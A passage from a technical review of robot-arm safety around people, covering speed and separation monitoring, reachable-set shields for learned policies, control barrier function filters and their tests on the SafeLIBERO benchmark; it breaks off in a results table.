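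An arm moving at an angle to the person can stay closer than one moving straight at them, but not as close as its approach speed alone suggests. If the example arm moves at 1.0 m/s, at 60 degrees to the line between it and the person, it approaches at only 0.5 m/s. It still needs about 0.97 m, rather than the 0.69 m for an arm moving straight at the person at 0.5 m/s, because it takes 0.3 s to brake from 1.0 m/s and the person keeps walking throughout.

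Measuring the person's speed can save more space. If the person is standing still, the example distance drops from 1.09 m to 0.45 m. That is enough only if the person stays still for the 0.4 s the robot takes to stop. A sudden step forward at 1.6 m/s would cover up to 0.64 m in that time. Pupa and colleagues assume that a person's motion changes slowly compared with the robot's. Assuming a constant human speed can also cause needless stops. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes the person's acceleration in a control barrier function.

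Faroni and colleagues use the speed limit earlier, when planning the path. Their cost is the expected duration of the motion, including the slowdowns that a nearby person will cause. A stretch of path that takes 1 s at 1.0 m/s takes 1.54 s if the limit there is 0.65 m/s. The planner may then choose a longer path that stays farther from the person, because the arm will finish sooner. Since the cost is in seconds, nobody has to choose how many centimetres of clearance justify a longer path, as they would with a hinge cost. A small extra term only breaks ties between equally fast paths.

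The method can also use a map of where people are likely to be. Suppose two places each have an independent 50% chance of being occupied. A person in the first would triple the time the arm takes to cover a stretch of its path, and a person in the second would double it. If both places are occupied, only the larger delay counts, so the expected time is 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25 times normal.

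This planner reduced execution time in simulation and in a real industrial cell. However, Faroni and colleagues set the person's speed to zero during planning because that speed is hard to predict. In the example, their formula would then predict no slowdown at 0.80 m, while a run-time limit that assumes a walking person would hold the arm to 0.65 m/s. The arm would still be safe, but the planner would choose its path using durations that were too short.

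### Setting zones from where people stand

Protective fields interrupt production when people walk through them. In a survey that Bajrami and colleagues cite, 75% of German system integrators said safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots. Engineers usually size protective fields for the worst case, without knowing how people will move around the cell.

Bajrami and colleagues mounted depth cameras in two working production cells and recorded people's positions over several shifts. Their software distinguishes people working at the cell from those just passing by. It then replays the recorded movements against several possible protective fields and counts the stops that each would have caused. It recommends the field with the smallest loss:

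loss = cₛ × stop rate + cₚ × (1 − v / v_nom)

Here cₛ is the production time lost per stop, cₚ is the penalty for running slowly, v is the highest speed the field permits, and v_nom is the robot's normal speed.

The distance required at a given speed does not depend on where operators usually stand, so a smaller field still requires a lower speed or harder braking. In the running example, reducing the field from 1.09 to 0.90 m lowers the permitted speed from 1.00 to 0.78 m/s. An arm that moved continuously at its limit would lose about 13 minutes of work per hour, so the smaller field would be worthwhile only if it prevented about 80 stops of 10 s each per hour. That many stops could occur beside a busy walkway, but not in a quiet corner.

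For one cell, the software recommended reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. Bajrami and colleagues call their results indicative because they studied only two cells and confidentiality agreements prevent them from publishing all the data. They also report no comparison with an unchanged cell, so other changes during the test period may have contributed to the gain.

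The software does not control the robot. A safety engineer reviews each recommendation, and the laser scanner still stops the robot, so a tracking error can lead to a poor recommendation but cannot disable the protection. The companies were still reluctant to change a safety setup that had passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that the method would be most useful before a cell enters service, but at that stage nobody can have recorded how people move around the finished cell.

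### Everywhere a person could be

The separation formula describes the whole encounter with one distance and two speeds. A reachable set preserves the geometry by including every position that a body part could occupy within a given time. If only the hand's top speed is known, the software can expand the hand's measured shape by that speed multiplied by the time, plus the measurement error. At 2 m/s, ignoring measurement error, the set extends 20 cm beyond the measured hand after 0.1 s and 60 cm after 0.3 s. A neural model of the body gives a more detailed shape, but only at one instant.

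Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a shield for learned policies from these sets. It works as follows:

1. The policy chooses a target for the joints, usually every 200 ms.
2. Every 4 ms, the shield plans a short step towards the target, followed by braking to a complete stop along the same path.
3. It encloses the arm's motion during the step and the braking in capsules, and does the same for everywhere the person's body could be during that time.
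4. If the capsules do not overlap, the arm takes the step. If they do, the arm follows the last braking motion that passed the check.

The arm starts at rest and takes a new step only if a safe stop will be available afterwards. If a later check fails, the arm can always use a stop that has already passed the check. This guarantee holds only if the person moves no faster than assumed, the tracking error stays within its bound, and the arm follows its planned trajectory. Unlike the results of training with a safety cost, it doesn't depend on what the policy learned.

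Thumm and Althoff tested the shield with a simulated six-joint arm and a motion recording of a person who walks to a table and works there. When the goals were random, an unshielded policy had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes. A large penalty for collisions did not improve that policy's training. The shielded policy had no dangerous collisions, and both policies succeeded in about 65% of episodes. Another 10% of the shielded episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, which speed and separation monitoring permits. The remaining 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way to the goal.

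In a second test, the shortest path to the goal led through the person. The unshielded policy still collided in about 25% of episodes late in training and never learned to go around the person. The shielded policy learned to go around, partly because collisions no longer cut its training episodes short. Both tests used the same recording with small changes in position and timing, and the recorded person could not react to the arm. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how well the policy would work around other people, but the safety guarantee covers any movement that meets its assumptions.

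### Human-Robot Gym

*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) added the shield to a simulated benchmark with eight tasks. The simulated person's movements come from recordings of real people. In a handover, the simulated person can wait with a natural-looking motion until the robot has done its part. The benchmark allows slow contact in the two handover tasks, because a robot that stops before anyone can touch it cannot hand anything over. In the other six, the robot has to stop before contact. The following table covers the six tasks on which the researchers trained policies.

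| Task | Shield's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | Stop before contact | Solved |
| Pick and place | Stop before contact | Solved |
| Lifting an object together | Stop before contact | Room for improvement |
| Handing an object to a person | Slow contact | Room for improvement |
| Taking an object from a person | Slow contact | Not solved |
| Stacking objects together | Stop before contact | Not solved |

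The tasks became harder mainly when they required more complex manipulation or when the person moved in more complex ways. In pick and place, the best policy succeeded in nearly 100% of episodes and outperformed the hand-written controller it had been rewarded for imitating. The published results show what a policy can achieve with a shield, in success rates and rewards. They don't include how often the shield intervened, so we can't tell from them whether the policy learned to keep its distance.

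The researchers also tested whether the policies had merely memorised the recordings. For the lifting task, they trained on seven recordings and tested on the other two, repeating this with five different splits. The policies performed only slightly worse on the recordings left out of training.

For handovers, the shield slows the arm to 5 mm/s before it can touch anyone. At that speed, the last centimetre takes 2 s.

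### When slow contact replaces distance

As an alternative to keeping distance, the standard allows power and force limiting, in which a robot may touch a person as long as the force, pressure or energy stays below a limit. The arm can then still be moving when the person reaches it, provided it is slow enough. In the running example, the separation formula gives a speed of 0.25 m/s at a distance of 0.51 m. If contact at that speed is acceptable, the arm can slow to 0.25 m/s by that distance and keep moving, instead of having to stop at 0.36 m.

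In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) note that a heavy arm moving at 0.25 m/s can exceed the force limits, and that even a light one at that speed can injure someone with a sharp edge. They extended the shield, now called SARA shield, to limit the kinetic energy of whichever link might touch the person. The limit depends on the body part, the shape of the link or tool, and whether the contact could trap the person.

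The shield uses geometry to decide whether trapping is possible. It rules out trapping a hand against a table, for example, if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The hand cannot reach the table during the period that the shield checks.
- The gap between the arm and the table stays wider than the hand.
- The arm is moving away from the table.

The arm's speed limit is much lower when a person's hand could become trapped. For a tool with a sharp edge, the energy limit is 0.02 J if the hand could become trapped and 0.375 J if it can move away freely. In one experiment, the arm's effective mass at the point of contact was 4.26 kg, so the two limits allow at most 0.10 and 0.42 m/s.

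To compare safety methods, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in the workspace of a stationary robot. They then simulated how far the robot would have got along its path under each method, as a percentage of what it would have covered without any protection. These are the averages for a blunt tool:

| Method | Share of path covered | Provably safe under the study's assumptions |
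|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Always stay below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Reachable sets, stop before contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Stay below 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming a stationary person | 83.4% | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% | Yes |
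| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

Replacing the fixed zone with reachable sets, still without allowing contact, gave the largest gain, 52 percentage points, partly because people worked so close to the robot that the fixed zone was rarely clear. Allowing slow contact added 23 points, and recognising when a person could not become trapped added another 10. On a real robot, with people who could see it moving, SARA shield covered 93.7% of the path, compared with 55.9% for the version that stops before contact.

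Thumm and colleagues also measured the force when the arm pressed against a certified measuring device. They tested four tool shapes against settings for five body parts, and no measurement exceeded its limit. They entered the person's position manually for these tests, so the results are evidence that the shield controls the arm's energy, but they don't show how well the system tracks people. In the other experiments, a motion-tracking system supplied the positions.

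SARA shield makes less cautious assumptions about the person than the separation formula does. It assumes that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, while ISO 13855 uses 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand. Over 0.3 s, the difference is 12 cm. The energy limit also counts only the robot's motion, because it assumes that people do not actively move into a harmful contact. If somebody swings a hand into a slow arm, the impact can be harder than the limit allows for. The limit covers only impact, so an arm carrying a hot pan still has to keep its distance, however slowly it moves.

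## How does a control barrier function enforce a distance?

A control barrier function limits how fast the arm's clearance may shrink. Like the speed limits in factory cells, it allows less speed at shorter distances. Those limits only slow the arm along its planned path, whereas a filter built on a control barrier function can also change the arm's direction.

### The barrier condition

Let d be the clearance and m the margin. The barrier function is the spare clearance:

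h = d − m

The filter accepts a command only if h falls no faster than α times its current value:

ḣ ≥ −α h

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. With α = 10 per second and 5 cm of spare clearance, the arm may approach the hazard at up to 0.5 m/s. With 1 cm to spare, the limit is 0.1 m/s, and at the margin the arm may not approach at all.

To see why h never becomes negative, multiply it by e^(αt). The product changes at the rate (ḣ + αh) e^(αt), which the condition keeps at zero or above. The product therefore never drops below its starting value, h(0), so:

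h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt)

The right-hand side shrinks but stays positive. An arm that starts with 5 cm to spare has at least 1.8 cm left after 0.1 s and 0.7 cm after 0.2 s.

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) compares this condition with two alternatives. Earlier barrier methods often required that h never decrease, which would stop the arm from approaching an object even from a metre away. Nagumo's theorem, an older result, requires only that h not decrease at the boundary, where h = 0. A controller that enforces only this can let the arm travel at full speed up to the boundary, where its command has to change abruptly. The barrier condition tightens gradually as the arm approaches. In general, α can be any function of h that increases through zero, but *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*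 (2021) notes that engineers often use a constant multiple of h, as here.

The condition also covers an arm that is already inside the margin. If the arm is 2 cm inside, h is −0.02 m, so with α = 10 it has to retreat at 0.2 m/s or more.

### One constraint for each guarded point

Near a hazard, the policy may issue a command that breaks the condition. The filter then looks for the closest command that satisfies it. With q̇_cmd for the joint velocities that the policy requests and q̇ for those that the filter sends to the arm, it solves:

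minimise ‖q̇ − q̇_cmd‖² subject to ∇sᵢ · Jᵢ(q) q̇ ≥ −α hᵢ for every guarded point i

Jᵢ is the Jacobian of point i, ∇sᵢ is the gradient of the signed distance at that point, and hᵢ is the point's spare clearance. The left-hand side is the rate at which the point's clearance changes. The problem is a quadratic program because its objective is quadratic in the joint velocities and its constraints are linear. If the policy outputs gripper motions, a controller first converts them into joint velocities.

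With a single constraint, the solution fits on one line, as Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, show. Write g for Jᵀ∇s and Ψ for g · q̇_cmd + αh. If Ψ is zero or positive, the filter passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise it sends:

q̇ = q̇_cmd − (Ψ / ‖g‖²) g

In the earlier two-joint example with a margin of 10 cm, the elbow has 5.1 cm to spare and g = (−0.50, 0). If the policy outputs 1.5 radians per second at the shoulder and 0.5 at the elbow joint, Ψ is −0.75 + 0.51 = −0.24, so the filter slows the shoulder to 1.02 radians per second and leaves the elbow joint's speed unchanged. The gripper's own constraint has no effect here because the gripper is 62 cm from the zone.

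The smallest change in joint velocities can take the gripper away from its task. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a constraint that draws the gripper towards its intended position. The program can violate this constraint at a penalty, so clearance takes priority when it conflicts with the task.

Guarding a finite set of points leaves gaps between them. Wilkinson and colleagues choose the points so that every part of the arm's surface lies within a distance ε of at least one, and then enlarge every obstacle by ε. If a guarded point stays outside the enlarged obstacle, everything within ε of that point stays outside the real one. Covering a seven-joint Franka FR3 arm took 30 points with ε = 10 cm and 121 with ε = 5 cm. Using fewer points speeds up the calculation but requires a larger ε, and with ε at 20 cm or more the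 program sometimes had no solution.

### How hard must the arm brake?

If a gripper heads straight for a wall as fast as the barrier allows, its speed is v = αh. Since h shrinks at the rate v, the speed has to fall at the rate αv. With α = 10 per second, the gripper has to brake at 5 m/s² when it moves at 0.5 m/s, but only at 1 m/s² when it has slowed to 0.1 m/s.

Under the braking-distance rule, the arm brakes as hard as it can throughout. If it decelerates at a constant rate a, its speed limit is √(2ah). The table compares the two limits for α = 10 per second and a = 5 m/s².

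| Spare clearance | Barrier limit | Deceleration the barrier requires | Braking-distance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.10 m/s | 1 m/s² | 0.32 m/s |
| 2.5 cm | 0.25 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | 0.50 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0.50 m/s | 5 m/s² | 0.71 m/s |
| 10 cm | 1.00 m/s | 10 m/s² | 1.00 m/s |
| 20 cm | 2.00 m/s | 20 m/s² | 1.41 m/s |

Close to the wall, the barrier is stricter than the braking-distance rule and slows the approach. A gripper that starts at 0.5 m/s, 5 cm from the margin, takes 0.39 s to come within 1 mm of it. Under the braking-distance rule, the gripper could hold its speed for 2.5 cm and stop at the margin after 0.15 s in total.

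Farther out, the barrier is too lenient. With 20 cm to spare, it allows 2 m/s, but this arm needs 40 cm to stop from that speed. Between 5 and 10 cm, the arm could still stop in time, but it cannot slow down as quickly as the barrier requires.

The designer can solve this by capping the speed at a/α, here 0.5 m/s, or by choosing a smaller α. The gripper from the earlier margin example moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes at 2.5 m/s², so α can be at most 5 per second. At that value, the gripper needs 10 cm of spare clearance, twice its stopping distance, to travel at full speed. These figures don't include a person's movement, which the separation formula adds.

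### Delays between commands

The proof that h stays positive assumes that the filter adjusts the command continuously. In practice, the filter computes commands at intervals, and the arm follows each one until the next arrives. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, point out that such a filter checks safety only at the instants when it computes a command.

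If the gripper moves towards the wall at speed αh for an interval Δt, its spare clearance falls from h to (1 − αΔt)h. The clearance stays non-negative only if αΔt is at most 1, so with α = 10 per second, the filter has to issue at least 10 commands per second. At 50 commands per second, each step uses at most a fifth of the spare clearance. At 5 commands per second, a gripper with 5 cm to spare could travel 10 cm and end up 5 cm inside the margin.

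The same bound applies to a point that moves in a straight line past any convex obstacle. In a corner, however, a filter that checks only the distance to the nearest wall could allow full speed towards a second wall 1 cm farther away, so each wall needs its own constraint.

VLA policies often issue several actions at once and then compute the next group while the arm moves. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) treats each group as a path for the gripper to follow and filters the joint velocities along it at a higher rate.

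The motors also need time to reach a commanded speed. Suppose they correct speed errors at a rate K, so that v̇ = K(αh − v) during a straight approach. The gripper then stays outside the margin only if α is at most K/4. With α = 10 per second, K must be at least 40 per second, which means a speed error shrinks by 63% in 25 ms. If K were 20, a gripper that started at 0.5 m/s with 5 cm to spare would overshoot the margin by 3 mm.

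Experiments show the same problem. Singletary and colleagues simulated a robot whose motors control its acceleration, with a simple controller that followed the filter's velocity commands. The robot kept its distance with α at 0.5 and 1, but not at 2. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (Bahati, Bena and Ames, 2025) tested a barrier filter on two walking robots near moving obstacles. The four-legged robot followed velocity commands well and stayed in the safe region, but the humanoid lagged behind its commands and briefly left the region, though without a collision.

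A larger α requires faster motors and more frequent commands, but it reduces how far a steady disturbance can push the robot into the margin. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed robot stays within a slightly larger region than intended. In the straight approach, if the gripper always moves 0.05 m/s faster than commanded, it ends up 0.05/α metres inside the margin, which is 5 mm with α = 10 and 2.5 cm with α = 2. The designer can widen the margin by that amount to compensate.

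### Moving hazards

A moving hand changes the clearance even when the arm stands still, so each constraint needs another term:

∇sᵢ · Jᵢ(q) q̇ + ∂sᵢ/∂t ≥ −α hᵢ

The term ∂sᵢ/∂t is the rate at which the hazard's own motion changes the distance, and it is negative when the hazard approaches. If a hand moves towards the gripper at speed w, the gripper may approach at no more than αh − w. With α = 10 and h = 5 cm, the gripper may approach at up to 0.3 m/s if the hand approaches at 0.2 m/s, but may not approach at all if the hand approaches at 0.5 m/s. If the hand approaches at 1.6 m/s, the gripper must retreat at 1.1 m/s or more.

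Leaving out this term can cause a violation. If the gripper moves at αh towards a hand that approaches at 0.5 m/s, the 5 cm are gone in 0.07 s.

Bahati and colleagues estimate the term at each location by subtracting the previous value of h from the current one and dividing by the time between them. Their system updates h about 10 times per second. Because the estimate is based on past motion, it lags when a hand suddenly speeds up.

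### How a barrier differs from a cost

A cost budget limits only the average, while a barrier limits every command at run time, whichever policy issued it.

The summed hinge cost earlier ranked path A as safer than path B, although path A collides. A barrier with a margin of zero would reject path A. Even with αΔt = 1, the barrier lets a clearance of 0.20 m shrink by at most 0.20 m in one step, and path A would shrink it by 0.21 m. Path B satisfies the barrier condition at every step.

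But a barrier does not teach the policy to go around an obstacle, as training with a cost can.

One distance function can serve both purposes. For example, a designer could train with the hinge cost max(0, 0.10 − d) and run a filter with h = d − 0.05. The policy would learn to keep 10 cm away where it can, and the filter would enforce the last 5 cm. The barrier condition can also become a training cost:

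c = max(0, −ḣ − αh)

This cost is zero whenever a command satisfies the barrier. With α = 10 and 5 cm to spare, it is 0.3 for a gripper approaching at 0.8 m/s and zero for one approaching at 0.4 m/s. A hinge cost on distance is the same for both grippers at that moment. The arm would still need the filter at run time.

### When a distance is not a valid barrier

The spare clearance works as a barrier only if the arm always has a command that satisfies the condition. The arm can lack such a command for several reasons.

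Some controllers command joint torques instead of velocities. A torque changes the arm's acceleration at once but its velocity only over time, so the torque does not appear in ḣ, and the filter's choice of torque cannot affect whether the condition holds. For this reason, *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes a safety function, which only describes space, from a barrier function, which also accounts for how the robot moves.

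One remedy is to apply the condition twice, by defining h₁ = ḣ + α₁h and requiring ḣ₁ ≥ −α₂h₁. In a straight approach at speed v, the arm must then brake at a rate of at least (α₁ + α₂)v − α₁α₂h. With both constants at 10 per second and a speed of 0.5 m/s, the required braking is zero with 10 cm to spare and 2 m/s² with 8 cm to spare, so the arm starts to brake earlier than under the simple barrier. Bahati and colleagues instead use backstepping, which subtracts a penalty from h that grows as the robot's velocity departs from a known safe velocity.

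**Vanishing gradients.** Sometimes no joint velocity can change the clearance, because Jᵀ∇s is zero. This happens when the two-joint arm is stretched out straight and a hand approaches its tip along the same line, since both joints can move the gripper only sideways at that instant. *VLPSA* assumes that this case never occurs at the edge of the safe region. The problem is permanent for the arm's fixed base, and Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that no command can protect the base from an approaching obstacle.

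A poorly chosen function h can also stop the filter from restricting commands. Brunke and colleagues simulated a simple model of a four-rotor drone, described by one position and its velocity, and defined the safe region as an ellipse in those two variables. Whenever the velocity was zero, the command had no immediate effect on h, so the filter allowed any command. The drone left the safe region even though the filter ran 1,000 times per second with α = 1, far inside the sampling limit.

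They propose switching to a known safe controller near such states or replacing the ellipse with several flat boundaries. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) also uses several barriers and adds an upper bound on the time between commands.

**Limited braking.** The definition in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* requires that a command within the robot's limits satisfy the condition. The example arm fails this test at 2 m/s with 20 cm to spare, because it would have to brake at 20 m/s² and can manage only 5. The designer can include the stopping distance in the barrier:

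h = d − m − v²/(2a)

When the arm moves straight toward a fixed obstacle, full braking then keeps h constant, so the arm always has a safe command. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) describes earlier work that used barriers similarly, to limit an arm's speed so that it can stop before it hits a person. For more complicated motions, reachability methods can compute the limit.

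**Conflicting constraints.** A gripper between a wall and a moving hand may have no safe command at all. If it has 1 cm to spare on the wall's side and 2 cm on the hand's side, and the hand approaches at 0.5 m/s, the hand's constraint requires a retreat at 0.3 m/s or more. The wall's constraint allows at most 0.1 m/s. (Both figures assume α = 10.)

When the program has no solution, engineers often let it violate the safety constraints at a heavy penalty. Wilkinson and colleagues note that this weakens the guarantee. The filter then weighs intrusion into the keep-out zone against changes to the command, so the distance is in effect a cost again.

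### Poisson safety functions

In simulations by Bahati and colleagues, a filter based on signed distance made the robot oscillate where the gradient jumps between two obstacles. They replace the distance with a function that solves Poisson's equation:

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f in free space, with h = 0 on every obstacle surface

The designer chooses f, which must be negative everywhere. The solution h resembles the steady temperature in a room with a heat source at every point and walls held at zero degrees. It is positive throughout the free space and has a nonzero slope at the surfaces, as a barrier requires. If f and the surfaces are smooth, h is also smooth, so the designer can differentiate it as many times as torque control requires.

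A gap of 40 cm between two flat walls shows how the functions differ. The signed distance rises from each wall to a peak of 20 cm, where its slope jumps from 1 to −1. With f = −5 per metre, the Poisson function at a distance x from one wall is:

h = x (0.4 − x) / 0.4

The function's slope is 1 at the wall and falls steadily to zero in the middle. Its value is 4.4 cm at a point 5 cm from the wall and 10 cm in the middle, which is 20 cm from the wall. Because the function does not measure distance, subtracting 5 cm from it would not produce a 5 cm margin. To get that margin, the software has to enlarge the obstacles before solving the equation.

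The speed limit changes too. With α = 10, a point 10 cm from the wall may approach it at 1.5 m/s instead of the 1.0 m/s allowed under the signed distance, so the designer has to check the braking again.

Bahati and colleagues can also make h rise more steeply near some obstacles than near others. This kept the robot from getting stuck in one simulation, but they still list deadlock as a limitation.

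Wilkinson and colleagues applied the method to a robot arm. They divided a cube with 2 m sides into a million voxels, each 2 cm wide, and solved the equation in an average of 2 ms on a powerful graphics processor. The quadratic program took another 3 ms. Because one function describes the whole scene, each guarded point needs only one constraint, however many obstacles there are.

In one test, an operator tried to steer the FR3 into boxes and spheres, and h stayed positive at the guarded points. In another, the researchers moved a second arm with a ball attached into the FR3's workspace, sometimes by hand, and the FR3 moved out of the way. These tests show that the calculation is fast enough for a real arm. They give less evidence of how often it would fail, because the paper does not report the number of trials or compare the filter with another one. The second arm's position came from its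 own joint sensors, which avoided the errors and blind spots a camera would have added. Building the map from three-dimensional camera data is still future work.

Wilkinson and colleagues also claim that a single function avoids conflicting constraints. This is true for one guarded point, which then has only one constraint, but two points on the same arm can still need opposite motions. If a gap closes from both sides, the function's gradient is zero at a point in the middle, which then has no direction of escape.

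### Barriers and potential fields

The repulsion in Khatib's potential field acts whenever the arm is within a distance ρ₀ of an obstacle, even if the arm is passing alongside it or moving away, whereas a barrier filter leaves such motions unchanged.

Singletary and colleagues proved that a designer can turn any repulsive potential U into a barrier for a robot that follows velocity commands exactly:

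h = 1/(1 + U) − δ

Here δ is a small positive constant. With Khatib's formula, η = 1, ρ₀ = 1 m and δ = 0.001, h reaches zero 2.2 cm from the obstacle's surface. The filter takes the pull towards the goal as the requested command and changes it only when necessary to satisfy the barrier condition. Singletary and colleagues conclude that potential fields are a special case of barriers, because the conversion does not work in reverse.

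In *A Comparative Study of Artificial Potential Fields and Reciprocal Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Li and Sun (2024) found that a repulsive potential is already a reciprocal barrier function, which grows to infinity at the boundary instead of falling to zero. Potential fields and barrier-function filters therefore differ mainly in how the controller uses the function.

Singletary and colleagues simulated a robot moving in a plane past two obstacles, keeping at least 0.5 m from each. With potential fields, the robot reached the goal when ρ₀ was 1 or 0.25, but it got stuck at 0.5 and began to oscillate at 0.1. The barrier filter worked without oscillation at every value of α they tried.

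They then flew a real four-rotor drone towards a point 5 m ahead, past obstacles and through doorways. The drone passed through a 0.7 m doorway with the barrier filter but not with potential fields, which also caused more oscillation. They had tuned the potential fields for the drone in simulation but kept α at 1 throughout. This is good evidence that barriers need less tuning, at least for one drone in five simple scenes. An arm has more points to guard, and its constraints can conflict in ways that a drone's do not.

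In the last scene, a wall blocked the way to the goal. The barrier filter stopped the drone smoothly but did not find a way around. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) concerns stable resting points of this kind, to which a robot returns after a small push. Bahati and colleagues say that all safety filters that do not look ahead have this problem. They suggest adding a navigation layer that steers the robot away from such places, much like the planner Khatib proposed in 1986.

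## How well do barrier filters protect a scene when a learned policy drives the arm?

In simulation, the best barrier filters have cut a learned policy's collisions by more than half, but only 50 to 60% of episodes end with the task complete and the obstacles undisturbed. The proof behind a barrier assumes that the filter has the correct position of every obstacle and accounts for every part of the arm that could hit one. In an unfamiliar scene, obstacle positions usually have to come from cameras. Several filters also guard only the gripper.

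### The SafeLIBERO benchmark

Most of the evidence comes from one VLA policy, Pi0.5, and one set of simulated tasks, *SafeLIBERO*. It extends LIBERO, an older benchmark of plain-language instructions such as "put the bowl on the stove". The arm rarely hits anything in LIBERO, so researchers at Tsinghua University added an everyday object to each scene as an obstacle, such as a wine bottle, a milk carton or a moka pot. SafeLIBERO has 16 tasks in four groups. Each task has two scenarios, one with the obstacle close to the target and one with it farther away but in the arm's path. Each scenario has 50 starting layouts, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

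The scoring code adds up how far the obstacle has moved along the three axes and records a collision if the total exceeds 1 mm. A shift of 0.4 mm along each axis therefore counts. The code monitors only the added obstacle, so the arm can knock over anything else without penalty. A collision does not end the episode, so a policy can still complete the task afterwards.

The same researchers built AEGIS, the first filter tested on the benchmark. Three later studies reran AEGIS next to a filter of their own. Wilkinson and colleagues compared it with VLPSA, and Zhen and colleagues with WBAG. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, compared it with a shield that guards several links of the arm. The studies changed the rules in different ways:

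| Study | Episodes per method | What counts as a collision | How the filter knows what to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VLSA* (AEGIS) | 1,600 | The added obstacle moves more than 1 mm | A vision-language model names one object |
| Wilkinson and colleagues (VLPSA) | 1,600 | Visible shapes overlap, or the obstacle moves without a recorded contact | Labels from the simulator |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, still hazards | 1,600 | The added obstacle moves more than 1 mm | A supplied caption or a vision-language model |
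| Agarwal and Raghunathan, moving hazards | 624 in each of six conditions | The hazard moves more than 1 mm from its scripted position | A supplied caption or a vision-language model |
| Zhen and colleagues (WBAG) | 1,600 | Any object not needed for the task moves more than 10 mm | Task roles from the simulator |

Success rates from different studies cannot be ranked against each other because the test conditions differ. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) takes the obstacle's position from the simulator, which removes perception errors. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) allows 900 steps per episode, while the AEGIS tests allowed 300, or 550 for the longest tasks.

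### AEGIS: one ellipsoid around the gripper

AEGIS, which *VLSA* introduces, guards the gripper against a single obstacle. It works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, a vision-language model names the object most likely to get in the way.
2. A detector finds that object in the camera image, and depth measurements supply points on its surface.
3. The software discards outlying points and fits the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. Another ellipsoid, with semi-axes of 6, 12 and 11 cm, encloses the gripper.
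4. The filter places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and measures the distance from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. While this distance is positive, the plane separates the two. The filter keeps turning the plane towards the orientation that gives the largest distance, which is the true gap.
5. A quadratic program then corrects the policy's command, with α = 10 per second.

The filter issues 20 commands per second, so in a straight approach one step can use at most half the spare clearance. Solving the program takes about 0.36 ms.

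These are the published results when the policy controls both the position and the rotation of the gripper:

| Task group | Avoidance, policy alone | Avoidance, AEGIS | Task success, policy alone | Task success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
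| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

In three of the four groups, the filter made the policy safer and more successful. An obstacle that the arm knocks over can hide the target or block the way to it, so avoiding the collision can also help the arm complete the task. On the Long tasks, which require moving two objects in turn, the filter made the policy less successful. More steps give the filter more chances to push the policy off course, though the study does not separate this from other causes.

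With average avoidance at 68.9% and average success at 67.5%, the robot could have completed a task without a collision anywhere from 36.4% to 67.5% of the time. The later studies measured this rate directly and found 54.4%, 51.06% and 49.75% for AEGIS on still obstacles. Their avoidance rates for AEGIS ranged from 69.25% to 73.0%, close to the original despite the different rules, so the main result has held up well.

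### VLPSA: the whole arm and the held object

VLPSA uses a Poisson safety function to protect points all over the arm. When the gripper closes on an object, the software adds sample points on a volume that encloses the object and moves them with the hand. The quadratic program keeps the same form and gains a constraint for each new point.

Under Wilkinson and colleagues' rules, avoidance was 23.1% for Pi0.5 alone, 73.0% with AEGIS and 91.2% with VLPSA. Collisions thus fell from 27.0% of episodes with AEGIS to 8.8% with VLPSA, about a third as many. Yet safe success was 54.4% with AEGIS and 52.1% with VLPSA, and the 95% confidence interval on each figure is ±2.4 points, so the two do not differ meaningfully. Subtracting the published rates from one another shows where the avoided collisions went:

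| Filter | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 30.8% | 4.8% | 46.1% |
| AEGIS | 54.4% | 13.7% | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| VLPSA without the held object | 38.0% | 14.2% | 38.7% | 9.1% |
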